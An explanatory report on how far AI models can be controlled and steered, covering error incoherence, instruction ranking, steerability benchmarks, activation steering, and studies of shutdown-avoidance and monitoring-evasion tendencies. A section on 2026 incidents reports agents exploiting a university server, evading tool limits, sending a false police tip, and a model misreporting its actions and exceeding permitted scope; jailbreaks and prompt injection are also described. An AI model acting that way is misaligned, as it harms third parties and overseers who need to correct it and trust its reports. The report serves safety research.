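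Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, added up over all the questions $q_i$ in a test:

$$\text{Incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{Variance}(q_i)}{\sum_i \text{Error}(q_i)}$$

Incoherence is 0 if every error repeats exactly and 1 if the errors have no consistent direction. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the hospital's assistant has an incoherence of 0.9 if its failures are random and 0 if they are systematic. Hägele and colleagues scored software tests this way, and for multiple-choice questions they used a related formula based on probabilities.

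The experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, whose weights are public. The tasks included graduate-level science questions, general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about AI risk, for example about the model being disconnected. The experiments generally repeated each question at least 30 times.

In every setting, errors were more incoherent when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Models usually reason for longer on hard questions, so Hägele and colleagues also compared runs on the same question. The longer half of the runs was about as accurate as the shorter half but much more incoherent. The extra length may be a symptom of the incoherence, because a model that has lost track of the problem may well go on for longer. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy rose, and incoherence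 fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, their remaining errors were also more consistent. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed the same or rose with size, although this trend was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues then trained small networks of various sizes to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function, a task where the goal is known exactly. As network size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, which suggests that the networks learned the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

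Averaging several o4-mini answers to each science question made variance inversely proportional to the number of answers and left bias unchanged, as the arithmetic of voting predicts.

### What each kind of failure means for control

Comparing several runs catches random failures only if people can do it before the system acts. If an agent deletes an email, running it again does not bring the email back. When people can't compare runs first, they have to rely on precautions that work whichever run goes wrong, such as narrow permissions and approval before irreversible steps.

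Once staff know about a systematic failure, they can work around it or ask the developer to retrain the model. Until then, it can do more harm than a random failure. In a study of a blood-pressure drug, random misreadings in both directions would partly cancel out over thousands of patients, while a constant error of ten points would shift the average by ten points.

The most worrying systematic failure is an AI system that consistently pursues a goal nobody intended, and perhaps works around people who try to correct it. Hägele and colleagues take their results as evidence that future failures will look more like industrial accidents than like this. In their example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. They still worry about goals that developers instil by mistake, and want relatively more research on reward hacking,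 in which a model earns a high score without doing what the developers wanted.

### Whether the result extends to future systems

Incoherence measures what share of a model's errors are random, not how many errors it makes. Suppose a model makes 20 systematic and 20 random errors in a thousand tasks, and its successor makes one systematic and four random. The random share has risen from 50% to 80%, even though both kinds of error have become rarer. The remaining systematic error could still be the most dangerous of the five.

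The measure can also rise because a model improves. For a single pass-or-fail test with success rate $p$, the variance is $p(1-p)$ and the total error is $1-p$, so incoherence equals $p$. If a model's success rate rises from 10% to 90%, its incoherence rises from 0.1 to 0.9, even though the model has become more dependable. The comparison of long and short runs on the same question is the most convincing part of the paper because it largely avoids this problem, since accuracy was similar in both groups.

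A larger problem is that a wrong answer to a science question is a poor proxy for a wrong goal. Hägele and colleagues could calculate bias only on tasks with known right answers, and they acknowledge that this limits what they can conclude about open-ended or hidden goals. A system with a hidden goal might also answer science questions correctly, because they have nothing to do with the goal.

They offer a theoretical reason to expect incoherence to last. Only a vanishingly small fraction of the ways a complex system could behave amount to steady pursuit of one objective, so developers should not expect to get such behaviour without considerable effort. But only a tiny fraction of possible networks write fluent English, and training routinely finds them. Companies now put much effort into training agents to finish long tasks, which rewards steady pursuit of an objective.

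The paper's models were among the leading ones in the summer of 2025, when 50% horizons were around two hours. Agents can now complete much longer tasks, which requires them to notice and correct many of their own slips. Their remaining failures could still be mostly random, but we can't tell from measurements on the older models.

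## How closely models follow instructions

To judge how well a model followed a request such as "make this summary easier to read," someone has to compare the output with what the user wanted changed and what the user wanted left alone. Many different summaries could satisfy that request, but an accurate, fluent one may still fail to. Scoring is simpler for science questions, where a computer can count a model's errors because each question has one right answer.

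### Where instructions come from

A model usually has instructions from several sources at once. Its developer has trained general rules into it, the system prompt and the user's request add more, and tools may bring in web pages, emails and documents, some of which contain sentences worded as commands. At the hypothetical hospital, the system prompt might forbid patients' names in any output, a researcher might ask for a table of patients, and a scanned letter might contain the words "forward this to all staff".

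The network receives the system prompt, the request and the letter as one sequence of tokens. Markers show where each part begins, but the same weights process all of them, and nothing in the network's design makes it follow one part over another. Developers therefore train models to rank instructions. They write examples in which instructions conflict, and reward the response that follows the instruction with more authority. The developer's rules usually come first, then the system prompt, then the user's request. Text that arrives through a tool counts as information and has no authority of its own. A well-trained assistant would leave the names out of the table and not forward the letter.

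This ranking is a trained tendency, so it sometimes fails. Prompt injections and jailbreaks exploit such failures. In a jailbreak, a user words a prompt so that the model breaks its developer's rules. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's memo *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, a few words have been enough to jailbreak every AI so far, and people often find such prompts within hours of a model's release.

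### What a model can produce and what people can get from it

A model can also miss what a user wants when no instructions conflict. Vafa and colleagues asked people to get an image model to reproduce one of its own pictures, and the model often failed to do so. People's best attempts scored 23% higher than their first ones on an automatic measure of similarity.

To find out how much of that gain came from learning, the researchers had a language model rewrite each person's first prompt without seeing the target or any of the results. With the same number of attempts, this blind rewriting achieved 52% of the human gain, and with 20 attempts it achieved 87%. So people got about half of their improvement from having more pictures to choose from, which required no understanding of how the image model responds to words.

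A model that can make only one picture is perfectly steerable, because it makes the right picture whenever someone asks for that one, but it is useless. Vafa and colleagues created a milder version by restricting the random starting points that an image model could use. People steered the restricted model more accurately, but it could no longer come as close to pictures from other models. Steerability and capability don't always trade off, though. DALL-E 3 makes better pictures than DALL-E 2, and people found it no harder to steer.

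Some of the difficulty comes from having to describe a picture in words. In a further experiment with 500 people, an image model offered two variations of the current picture in each round, and people chose one or kept what they had. Reinforcement learning on simulated users had set how different the variations should be. The final picture was closer to the target than the first in 74% of cases, compared with 55% when people rewrote their prompts, and the average gain in similarity was about twice as large. Both conditions used the same image model, so a better way of giving instructions was enough to help. But the model was small and old, and the experiment measured progress towards the target, not whether people were satisfied with the result.

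Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) study the same problem in *GenCtrl*, using definitions from control theory, the branch of engineering behind thermostats and autopilots. They call an outcome reachable from a given start of a conversation if some series of user messages leads to it. They call a model controllable over a range of outcomes if users can reach all of them from every start or, in the experiments, from at least 90% of starts. This definition of "controllable" is narrower than the ability to direct, stop and correct a system.

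Nobody can try every possible message, so Cheng and colleagues draw messages at random and calculate how many they need. They might divide a scale of formality into $N$ bands and look for every band that a random message hits with probability at least $p$. The chance that $m$ attempts all miss one such band is at most $(1-p)^m$, so the chance of overlooking any of them is at most $N(1-p)^m$. To keep that below $\delta$, they need

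$$m \ge \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)}$$

attempts, and never fewer than $N$. With ten bands and both $p$ and $\delta$ at 0.05, the answer is 104. If a band never turns up in 104 attempts, people who word their requests in the same way have little chance of reaching it. Someone who words them differently might still succeed.

In one test, three small language models wrote stories with a requested formality between 0 and 1. After each story, the next message gave the model the requested score and the score it had produced. Within five turns, two of the models covered the whole range when the prompt included five examples, but none did without examples. A model can cover the range and still miss the requested value, and the models often overshot in response to feedback. In a comparison of Qwen models without examples, even the largest, with 14 billion weights, missed the requested formality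 by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for choosing a formality at random.

A model's steerability varies from task to task, as its capabilities do. Gemma3-4B was poor at matching a requested level of formality but almost perfect at producing an odd or even number on request.

### Steering error and side effects

*A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* measures steerability by treating each text as a point in a "goal space" whose four coordinates are reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Each coordinate is calculated with a fixed formula (reading difficulty, for example, depends on the length of words and sentences) and scaled to run from 0 to 1. When a model rewrites a text, the steering error is the distance $\lVert z^* - \hat{z} \rVert$ between the user's goal $z^*$ and the model's output $\hat{z}$.

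Two coordinates are enough to show how this works. Suppose a user wants a very simple text to become as hard to read as the scale allows, with no change in formality. The requested move is (1, 0). The model's rewrite moves the text by (0.6, 0.5), so it is harder to read but also much more formal. It falls 0.4 short in the requested direction, and it has a side effect of 0.5 in a direction the user didn't ask for. The shortfall and the side effect are at right angles, so Pythagoras' theorem gives the total error:

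$$\sqrt{0.4^2 + 0.5^2} = 0.64$$

A shortfall of 0.4 is more serious if the user asked for a small change than if the user asked for a large one. The paper therefore divides the error along the requested direction, $e_{\parallel}$, by the length of the requested move, and the error at right angles to it, $e_{\perp}$, by the length of the move that the model actually made:

$$\text{miscalibration} = \frac{e_{\parallel}}{\lVert z^* - z_0 \rVert} \qquad \text{orthogonality} = \frac{e_{\perp}}{\lVert \hat{z} - z_0 \rVert}$$

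In the example, miscalibration is 0.4 / 1 = 0.4. The text moved a distance of √(0.6² + 0.5²) = 0.78, so orthogonality is 0.5 / 0.78 = 0.64, which matches the total error only by coincidence. An orthogonality of 0 means the text moved only along the requested direction, and 1 means all of its movement was a side effect.

The main test had 2,048 requests, from 64 texts with 32 goals each. Every request asked for changes to three of the four properties, so the fourth should have stayed the same. Larger models were better at changing a text by the right amount. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights to 0.455 for the version with 70 billion. Some miscalibration was unavoidable because the prompts used vague words such as "slightly" and "much".

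Side effects improved far less than calibration. Llama 3.3 70B did best in its family, but its median orthogonality was 0.718, which means a typical rewrite moved slightly further in unrequested directions than in the requested one. Its median steering error was 0.452, compared with 0.770 for picking values at random. OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen models showed the same pattern of better calibration and persistent side effects.

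Many side effects follow associations common in ordinary writing. When a prompt asked Llama 3.3 70B for a harder text and didn't mention formality, the text usually became more formal too. The model's median error was 0.404 when a request changed difficulty and formality in the same direction, and 0.535 when it changed them in opposite directions. The test deliberately includes unusual combinations as often as common ones, so models probably do worse on it than they would on everyday requests. The tested models are also old now, with GPT-4.1 and o3-mini among the newest.

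### What prompting and training repaired

More detailed prompts helped a model change a text by the right amount. In the best case, median miscalibration for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.667 to 0.444. But the prompts did little to reduce side effects, which remained severe even when the prompts told the model not to change anything else.

Choosing the best of several attempts worked better. With four attempts, Llama 3.1 8B had a median steering error of 0.404, compared with 0.429 for GPT-4.1 with one attempt. The small model could evidently produce better rewrites than it usually did. Vafa and colleagues found the same gap with pictures. But each doubling of the number of attempts reduced the error by at most 0.031, and someone must be able to tell which attempt is best.

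The researchers also trained Llama 3.1 8B with reinforcement learning, using the steering error to set the reward. This was an easier problem with only two properties, difficulty and formality, and each request changed one of them. The averages were:

| Llama 3.1 8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 attempts | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
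| After training | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Training removed most of the miscalibration, and one attempt by the trained model beat the best of 128 attempts by the original. Training did not reduce side effects. However, the original model's low orthogonality is partly misleading, because it copied the text unchanged in 13% of cases, which the trained model never did, and a copy has no side effects.

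*A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* also counts it as progress that training made side effects about equally common whether a request changed difficulty and formality in the same direction or in opposite ones. This happened mainly because the model got worse at same-direction requests, which had been easier. Their orthogonality score, where lower is better, rose from 0.216 to 0.322, while the score for opposite-direction requests barely improved, from 0.330 to 0.317. The difference between the two therefore fell from 0.114 to 0.005.

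Rewarding the model only for avoiding side effects didn't work either. Orthogonality fell to 0.025, but miscalibration rose to 1.463, which is worse than leaving every text unchanged.

This kind of training needs a formula that can score the result. Such formulas exist for reading difficulty, but not for most of what people ask for, such as a tactful tone or a convincing argument. Researchers can also steer a model by changing its internal numerical states while it runs, without relying on the wording of a prompt.

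### Whether more capable models are harder to steer

Some AI researchers expect control to get harder as AI becomes more capable. One of their arguments is instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that systems with very different goals would adopt similar strategies, such as avoiding shutdown, because these help with almost any goal. A more capable system would be better at such strategies and so better at resisting correction.

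*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) tests this hypothesis. The study used 76 written scenarios that gave a model an opportunity to propose deceiving people, avoiding shutdown, copying itself or evading monitoring. Each prompt ended with a short suffix telling the model either to prioritize completing its objective without interruption or to be transparent and accept being overridden. GPT-5.2 then judged whether each response proposed or endorsed one of the strategies. Hoscilowicz tested two sizes of Qwen3, each in a version with only pre-training (Base), one trained to follow instructions (Instruct) and one trained for long reasoning (Thinking).

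| Qwen3 model | Strategies with the suffix encouraging them | Strategies with the suffix forbidding them | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B Base | 65.9% | 23.5% | 42.4 |
| 4B Instruct | 71.8% | 4.2% | 67.6 |
| 4B Thinking | 81.7% | 9.9% | 71.8 |
| 30B Base | 60.0% | 25.4% | 34.7 |
| 30B Instruct | 81.7% | 2.8% | 78.9 |
| 30B Thinking | 73.2% | 4.2% | 69.0 |

A suffix of one or two sentences greatly changed the models' answers, and the effect was much larger in models trained to follow instructions. The evidence that model size matters is weaker. With the suffix that forbids the strategies, the larger Instruct model did better than the smaller one by a single response, and Hoscilowicz advises against drawing conclusions from differences of a few points. The larger trained models also refused about 20% of these prompts outright, compared with 3% to 6% for the smaller ones, which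 accounts for some of the improvement.

The study has no results for prompts without a suffix, so it is unclear how much the suffix forbidding these strategies changed the answers. A model might rarely have proposed them anyway. Each model answered each prompt only once, so the results don't show how consistent its answers would be. The models also only described what they would do, without acting on it. People who worry about losing control of systems far more capable than humans would not expect to see that happen in a 30-billion-parameter model answering written questions.

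MIRI, which warns that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity, argues that developers have very little control even over current systems. One of its main examples is Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In 2025 xAI instructed Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated. Grok then called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic remarks. Musk said he had tried to correct Grok through its system prompt without success, and blamed the underlying model. He admitted that Grok had been "too eager to please and be manipulated". xAI eventually had to instruct Grok not to look up what Musk, the company or Grok itself had said on controversial subjects.

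The Grok episode is compatible with Hoscilowicz's results. The Qwen3 models changed their answers a great deal in response to a short text, and Musk said Grok was also too easy to influence. Hoscilowicz measured how much a prompt could change a model's answers. xAI's problem was that it could not predict what else a prompt would change, or stop other people from changing Grok's behaviour. MIRI's examples support the claim that developers cannot guarantee a model's behaviour. They are weaker evidence for "very limited ability", because the memo lists failures without reporting how often instructions work.

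Hoscilowicz makes a related distinction between authorised steerability, which is how well a model's builders and users can direct it, and unauthorised steerability, which is how easily attackers can. Developers want more of the first and less of the second, but both suffixes in the experiment relied on the same responsiveness to text. The problem is worst when a company publishes a model's weights, because attackers can then retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Keeping the weights private and offering the model only through the company's servers makes this much harder, but doesn't prevent jailbreaks.

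So far, there is little evidence from writing and image tasks that capability itself makes models harder to steer. In the formality test by Cheng and colleagues, larger Qwen models covered more of the formality range and came closer to the requested level, although most of the gain in accuracy came among the smallest models. In the text-rewriting study, larger models had less miscalibration and similar side effects. But none of these tasks gave a model a reason to depart from its instructions, whereas an agent on a long job may be unable to finish its task without exceeding its limits.

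### Agents that exceeded their limits in 2026

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites. In most of them, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one evaluation, Claude Mythos Preview got an error from a university's public analysis tool, found a weakness in the university's software, used it to run commands on the server and finished the calculation. Claude Mythos 5 twice obtained public data without paying the provider's fee. Several models evaded a limit that Anthropic had put on some of its web-reading tools to protect against attacks.

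Other cases had little to do with persistence. In one evaluation, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission of a form, but it submitted several times because it expected another confirmation page. In July the same model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide while working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information but didn't mention submitting forms. Based on the transcript, Anthropic believes Claude was making up example content and not trying to deceive anyone. The police system marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic discovered the incident more than two months later.

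A clearer instruction might have prevented the false tip, but it would not have helped when Haiku misjudged how a form worked. The models that worked around restrictions had already seen a sign that they should stop. Anthropic reports that the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact, and considers them much less severe than the security incidents it disclosed in July and September.

Training seems to have contributed to Claude bypassing safeguards. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Anthropic is removing or repairing training environments that rewarded models for getting around the restrictions on their tools. It is also extending its alignment training from coding to web search and computer use. In Anthropic's tests, new automatic checks blocked all the reported cases, though a check is likely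 to do well on cases its designers already know about. Anthropic accepts that training alone may not prevent such actions, and has cut off live internet access in its internal evaluations for now.

OpenAI had run into a similar problem a few weeks earlier. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved the model after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that Astra behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, did not accurately disclose what it had done in some tests, and tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking back. Yet Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model had become better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing them.

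Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its permitted scope and letting it push through obstacles. An agent should retry a connection that times out but accept a server's refusal to log it in. Training that rewards an agent for finishing its task may teach it to get past both obstacles. GPT-6.1 Astra became more capable and less steerable at the same time, which makes it better evidence for the pessimists than anything in the writing tests. The loss of steerability may not be permanent, because OpenAI released the more capable GPT-6.2 Astra in November and presumably judged that it met the standard its predecessor had missed.

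Agents may break limits more or less often in tests than in ordinary use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models at OpenAI decided what to do when they met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable situations in real use. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect descriptions of the evaluation's purpose moved its success rate substantially in opposite directions.

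Failure rates from such tests may therefore overstate how often agents ignore restrictions in real use. The failures could still cause harm, since several of Anthropic's evaluations were connected to real websites. The tests are also still useful for choosing which model to release. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that scored better in the evaluations also tended to do better in real use.

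## Steering a model through its internal activations

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by altering the numbers it computes while predicting its next token. The weights and the prompt stay the same, so an operator can strengthen or weaken the change between requests, or switch it off.

### Concepts as directions

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Llama 3.1 8B. Each of that model's 32 layers reads the list and adds something to it. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations. In "she moored the boat at the bank", the list for "bank" starts out much as it would in any other sentence, and later layers add what the earlier words imply about the word's meaning.

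Mathematically, 4,096 numbers are a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. According to the linear representation hypothesis, many concepts correspond to directions in this space, so going from a calm text to an angry one means moving in roughly the same direction whatever the text is about. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) note in *Steering LLMs?* that some researchers dispute this. A related hypothesis, superposition, is that a model can represent more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that often overlap slightly. A push along one direction would then also be a small push along others.

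### Building a steering vector

To make a model use emojis, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, start with 50 texts that contain emojis and 50 that don't. They run the model over all of them and record its activations $h$ at one layer. The steering vector $v$ is the difference between the two averages:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{with}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without}}$$

Here $\bar{h}_{\text{with}}$ is the average over the texts that contain emojis, and $\bar{h}_{\text{without}}$ the average over those that don't. While the model writes its answer, the software replaces the activations at that layer, at every step, with

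$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $\alpha$ is the steering strength. A negative $\alpha$ pushes the model away from the concept.

Suppose a model had only two activations, which averaged (3, 1) on texts with emojis and (1, 2) on texts without. The steering vector would be the difference, (2, −1), and adding it with a strength of 1.5 would move a state of (0, 3) to (3, 1.5). The vector contains every average difference between the two sets of texts, so if the texts with emojis were also chattier, it would make the model chattier too. Contrastive activation addition, a widely used version of the method, reduces this risk by using pairs of opposite answers to the same question.

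Another variant trains a probe, a simple classifier that distinguishes the two sets of activations, and uses the probe's weights as the vector. A third uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild activations by combining only a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Researchers work out what each feature stands for and steer the model by fixing a feature at a chosen value. Training the autoencoder requires no labelled examples, but researchers can misinterpret its features.

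A direction that detects a concept well may steer a model poorly. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) tested both uses with 500 concepts on two Gemma 2 models. For detection, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, difference-of-means vectors scored 0.942 and probes 0.940. For steering, an AI judge gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it expressed the concept, whether it addressed the instruction and how fluent it was. The harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero, averaged 0.239 for difference of means and 0.098 for probes. A probe finds whatever feature separates the examples most easily, and the model may make little use of that feature when it writes.

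### How strongly to steer

Fan and colleagues steered three small models toward 150 concepts on 50 prompts, at up to 45 strengths, and collected 1.4 million answers. An AI judge, which mostly agreed with human raters, labeled the answers as understeered, successful or oversteered. For example, if the model should use emojis while explaining machine learning, an answer without any is understeered, an explanation with a few is successful, and a long row of emojis is oversteered.

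As $\alpha$ grew, the success rate first rose and then fell. Averaged over all strengths, between 11% and 23% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model and the type of vector. These averages include many settings that were too weak or too strong, so a well-chosen strength can do better. But the right strength is hard to guess, because for some concepts the output went from unaffected to gibberish within a narrow range of $\alpha$, while for others a wide range of strengths worked. The choice of prompt also mattered, but less. On two of the models, probe vectors needed about twenty times the strength of difference-of-means vectors.

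Operators may not have to generate a full answer at every steering strength. Fan and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the outcome of steering from activations during the first few tokens of an answer. For difference-of-means vectors, a search guided by this classifier found a working strength about 98% as often as an exhaustive search and generated about 11% as much text.

### Which concepts respond

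In the same experiment, surface features such as emojis and capital letters were the hardest to steer. Success rates for them were roughly half those for broader behaviours, such as asking a clarifying question or adopting a persona.

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, tested this more systematically with a benchmark called SteerEval, which has goals at three levels of detail. One set starts with the broad aim of expressing autonomy. The next level asks the model to do so by presenting decisions as self-made, and the last requires the word "self-authored". The results for personality goals on Gemma 2 9B, on a scale from 0 to 4 that again combines concept, instruction and fluency, were:

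| Method | Broad aim | Manner of expression | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.58 | 1.01 | 0.06 |
| Prompt | 2.99 | 3.21 | 3.17 |
| Difference of means | 3.10 | 3.10 | 0.05 |
| Vector trained on preferred answers | 3.04 | 3.48 | 2.12 |

Adding a vector worked as well as prompting for broad aims. For exact wording, difference of means had no effect, and even the trained vector did much worse than a prompt. One likely reason is that the software adds the same vector at every token, whereas a particular word belongs in only one or two places. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) supports this explanation. Its method imitates the effect of a prompt by varying the vector's strength from token to token. This improved steering, although prompts remained better for complex instructions.

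Concepts also become steerable at different times during training. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (She, Li and colleagues, 2025) used vectors to try to steer saved copies of a model, taken from successive stages of training, towards six emotions. Vectors for anger had no noticeable effect until about 68% of the way through training, when their effect rose sharply. Fear also became steerable fairly early, but sadness, surprise and disgust became steerable later and to a lesser degree. Prompts could get angry text from the model well before vectors could. The paper links the change to linear separability, meaning how cleanly a flat boundary divides the activations of texts with and without the concept.

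Researchers disagree about whether such measures can predict what will be steerable. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), a linear measure ranked concepts by steerability with correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025), which covers 50 behaviours including personality traits and impersonations of public figures, the separation between examples did not predict success. Both results may be right, because the first comes from tests in which the target was a single token and the second from much more loosely defined behaviours. If so, the prediction fails for much of what people would want to control, even though it works for single-token targets, where steering is easiest to measure.

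### What steering costs

When people asked models to rewrite texts, the side effects appeared as steering error in the finished text. Changing a model's activations can do wider damage, because later layers also use them for everything else the model is doing.

In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) measured this with Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire that automatically picks sparse autoencoder features and their values. They asked two Llama models 171 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, while steering them towards 14 behaviours such as being funny, concise or empathetic. An AI judge scored the behaviour from 0 to 5.

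| Method | Behaviour, 8B model | Accuracy, 8B model | Behaviour, 70B model | Accuracy, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 2.78 | 64.1% | 3.09 | 85.5% |
| Prompt | 2.98 | 66.2% | 3.11 | 86.9% |
| Auto Steer | 3.34 | 46.3% | 3.57 | 73.4% |
| Both | 3.86 | 52.9% | 3.33 | 79.0% |

Auto Steer changed behaviour more than prompting did, but it lowered accuracy by 20 points on the smaller model and 13 on the larger one. On the smaller model, coherence also fell from 4.6 to 2.2 out of 5. The drop in accuracy varied widely between behaviours. The 8B model was 61% accurate when steered to be concise, but 25% accurate, about the same as guessing, when steered to be "educational and accessible".

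The comparison makes prompting look somewhat better than it is, because prompting hardly changed the larger model's behaviour and so could do little harm. Auto Steer also sets its steering strength automatically, and a weaker setting might have done less harm.

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, looked for such settings. He used contrastive activation addition to increase or decrease seven behaviours, including flattery and refusal, in four models with 7 or 8 billion weights. For each of the 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction, he chose the steering strength that had the largest effect while keeping the estimated loss on three general benchmarks within a fixed limit. He then tested that choice on new questions.

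With a budget of one percentage point, 32 of the 56 combinations had no useful setting, and only nine of the other 24 passed the second test. Forty combinations passed with a budget of three points, and 43 passed with five. The tests were cautious, so some failures with the one-point budget may reflect small samples rather than real damage.

Staying within the budget did not protect abilities outside the three benchmarks. At the three-point setting, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by about ten points on average, although this figure is rough because each model was tested on only 64 problems. Effects on multiple-choice answers didn't always carry over to free text. Steering changed flattery as intended in both directions, but answers contained more made-up content whether Raj steered towards hallucination or away from it.

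Steering can make a model more accurate. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) describes a method that changes only selected parts of the activations and steers towards correct answers. It raised the accuracy of Qwen3-30B on a set of yes-or-no questions from 86.8% to 88.7%, and usually gained one to three points elsewhere. But this method targets accuracy itself. It is harder to steer a model towards caution or politeness while keeping its accuracy the same.

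Superposition suggests that side effects should follow from the overlap between directions. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) tested this with 67 behaviours on three models and found that similarity between vectors explained at most 23% of the effects. In some cases, steering towards one behaviour strengthened a second, but steering towards the second weakened the first. A more elaborate forecasting method could predict many of these effects in advance, so operators could use it to decide which ones to check.

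### Whether steering beats asking

On the AxBench benchmark, prompting scored 0.894 out of 2. The best kind of fine-tuning (further training on examples) scored 0.741, the best steering method 0.543, and sparse autoencoders 0.165. Jørgensen and Hansen argue that this comparison was unfair to sparse autoencoders. They labelled the autoencoders' features by matching them with the tags on Stack Exchange posts, and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. The autoencoders' scores rose close to those of LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, but stayed below prompting. They describe steering through features as "controlled damage" that is more useful for research than in products.

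*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison so far, covering 23 methods and 15 measures. Every steering method that expressed concepts more strongly than prompting, including the one from *Steer Like the LLM*, also had more side effects. In languages other than English, the intended effect mostly remained, but answers tended to become less relevant and less fluent.

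*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) describes a newer steering method that did better than prompting on truthfulness, personality and emotion with all three models, although prompting still did better on AxBench. So steering looks most competitive for broad traits, as it was in SteerEval. Prompting also has an advantage because developers train models to follow prompts but not to work with altered activations.

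A steering vector isn't part of the text, so it can't get lost during a long job as a prompt can. These scores don't measure that advantage. Summer Yue thinks her email agent lost a prompt this way when it dropped her instruction not to delete anything until she told it to. But that instruction depends on a specific later event, and steering vectors have done worst with specific and complex instructions. Steering also requires access to the model's internals, so customers of a company that keeps its weights private can't use it unless the company offers it.

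### Adjusting the output probabilities

A related method, contrastive decoding, leaves the activations alone and changes the scores from which the model picks its next token. These scores are called logits, and each extra point multiplies a token's odds by about 2.7. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, run the same model with two system prompts, the one they want it to follow and a default such as "You are a helpful assistant". They then exaggerate the difference:

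$$z = z_{\text{custom}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{custom}} - z_{\text{default}})$$

In their example, a model that should answer like a six-year-old gives the melting point of iron as 1,538°C. Suppose, using invented figures, that the token for that number has a logit of 5 with the default prompt and 2 with the child prompt, while "very" has 0 and 1. With the child prompt alone, the number is still 2.7 times as likely as "very". With $\alpha = 1$, the number's logit becomes 2 + (2 − 5) = −1 and that of "very" becomes 1 + (1 − 0) = 2, so "very" is now about 20 times as likely as the number.

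In tests on five open models, steering again helped only within a certain range of strengths. At a strength of $\alpha = 1$, every model's accuracy in following formatting and length instructions rose, by 1 to 8.5 points. At $\alpha = 2$, four of the five models did worse than with no steering.

The method also made models refuse more legitimate questions. When Llama 3.1 8B was told to answer only questions in one field, setting $\alpha = 1$ raised its refusals of off-topic questions from 18% to 61% but lowered its acceptance of legitimate questions from 99% to 73%. Dong and colleagues describe acceptance as stable, but it fell in all five models in their results. The method needs two calculations for every token and access to the logits, but no examples or search for a layer.

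### Control across models of different sizes

Most of this evidence comes from open models with fewer than 10 billion weights answering single prompts. Results on how model size affects steering are mixed. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* that contrastive activation addition became less effective as models grew from 7 to 70 billion weights. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, the number of steerable concepts rose from 5 of 23 in a model with 160 million weights to 9 of 23 in one with 6.9 billion. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports that steering worked in five models with 24 to 72 billion weights, but the effect was five times as large in Gemma 2 27B as in a 70-billion-weight Llama model. Differences between model families may therefore matter more than size.

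Larger models may also be better at recovering from steering. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered Llama 3.3 70B off topic while it answered questions. In 3.8% of cases, the model interrupted itself with a remark such as "wait, that's not right" and returned to the question while the steering was still active. Smaller models did this less often. Such recovery would help protect a model from an attacker who tampers with its activations, but it would also hinder an operator who steers the model for safety.

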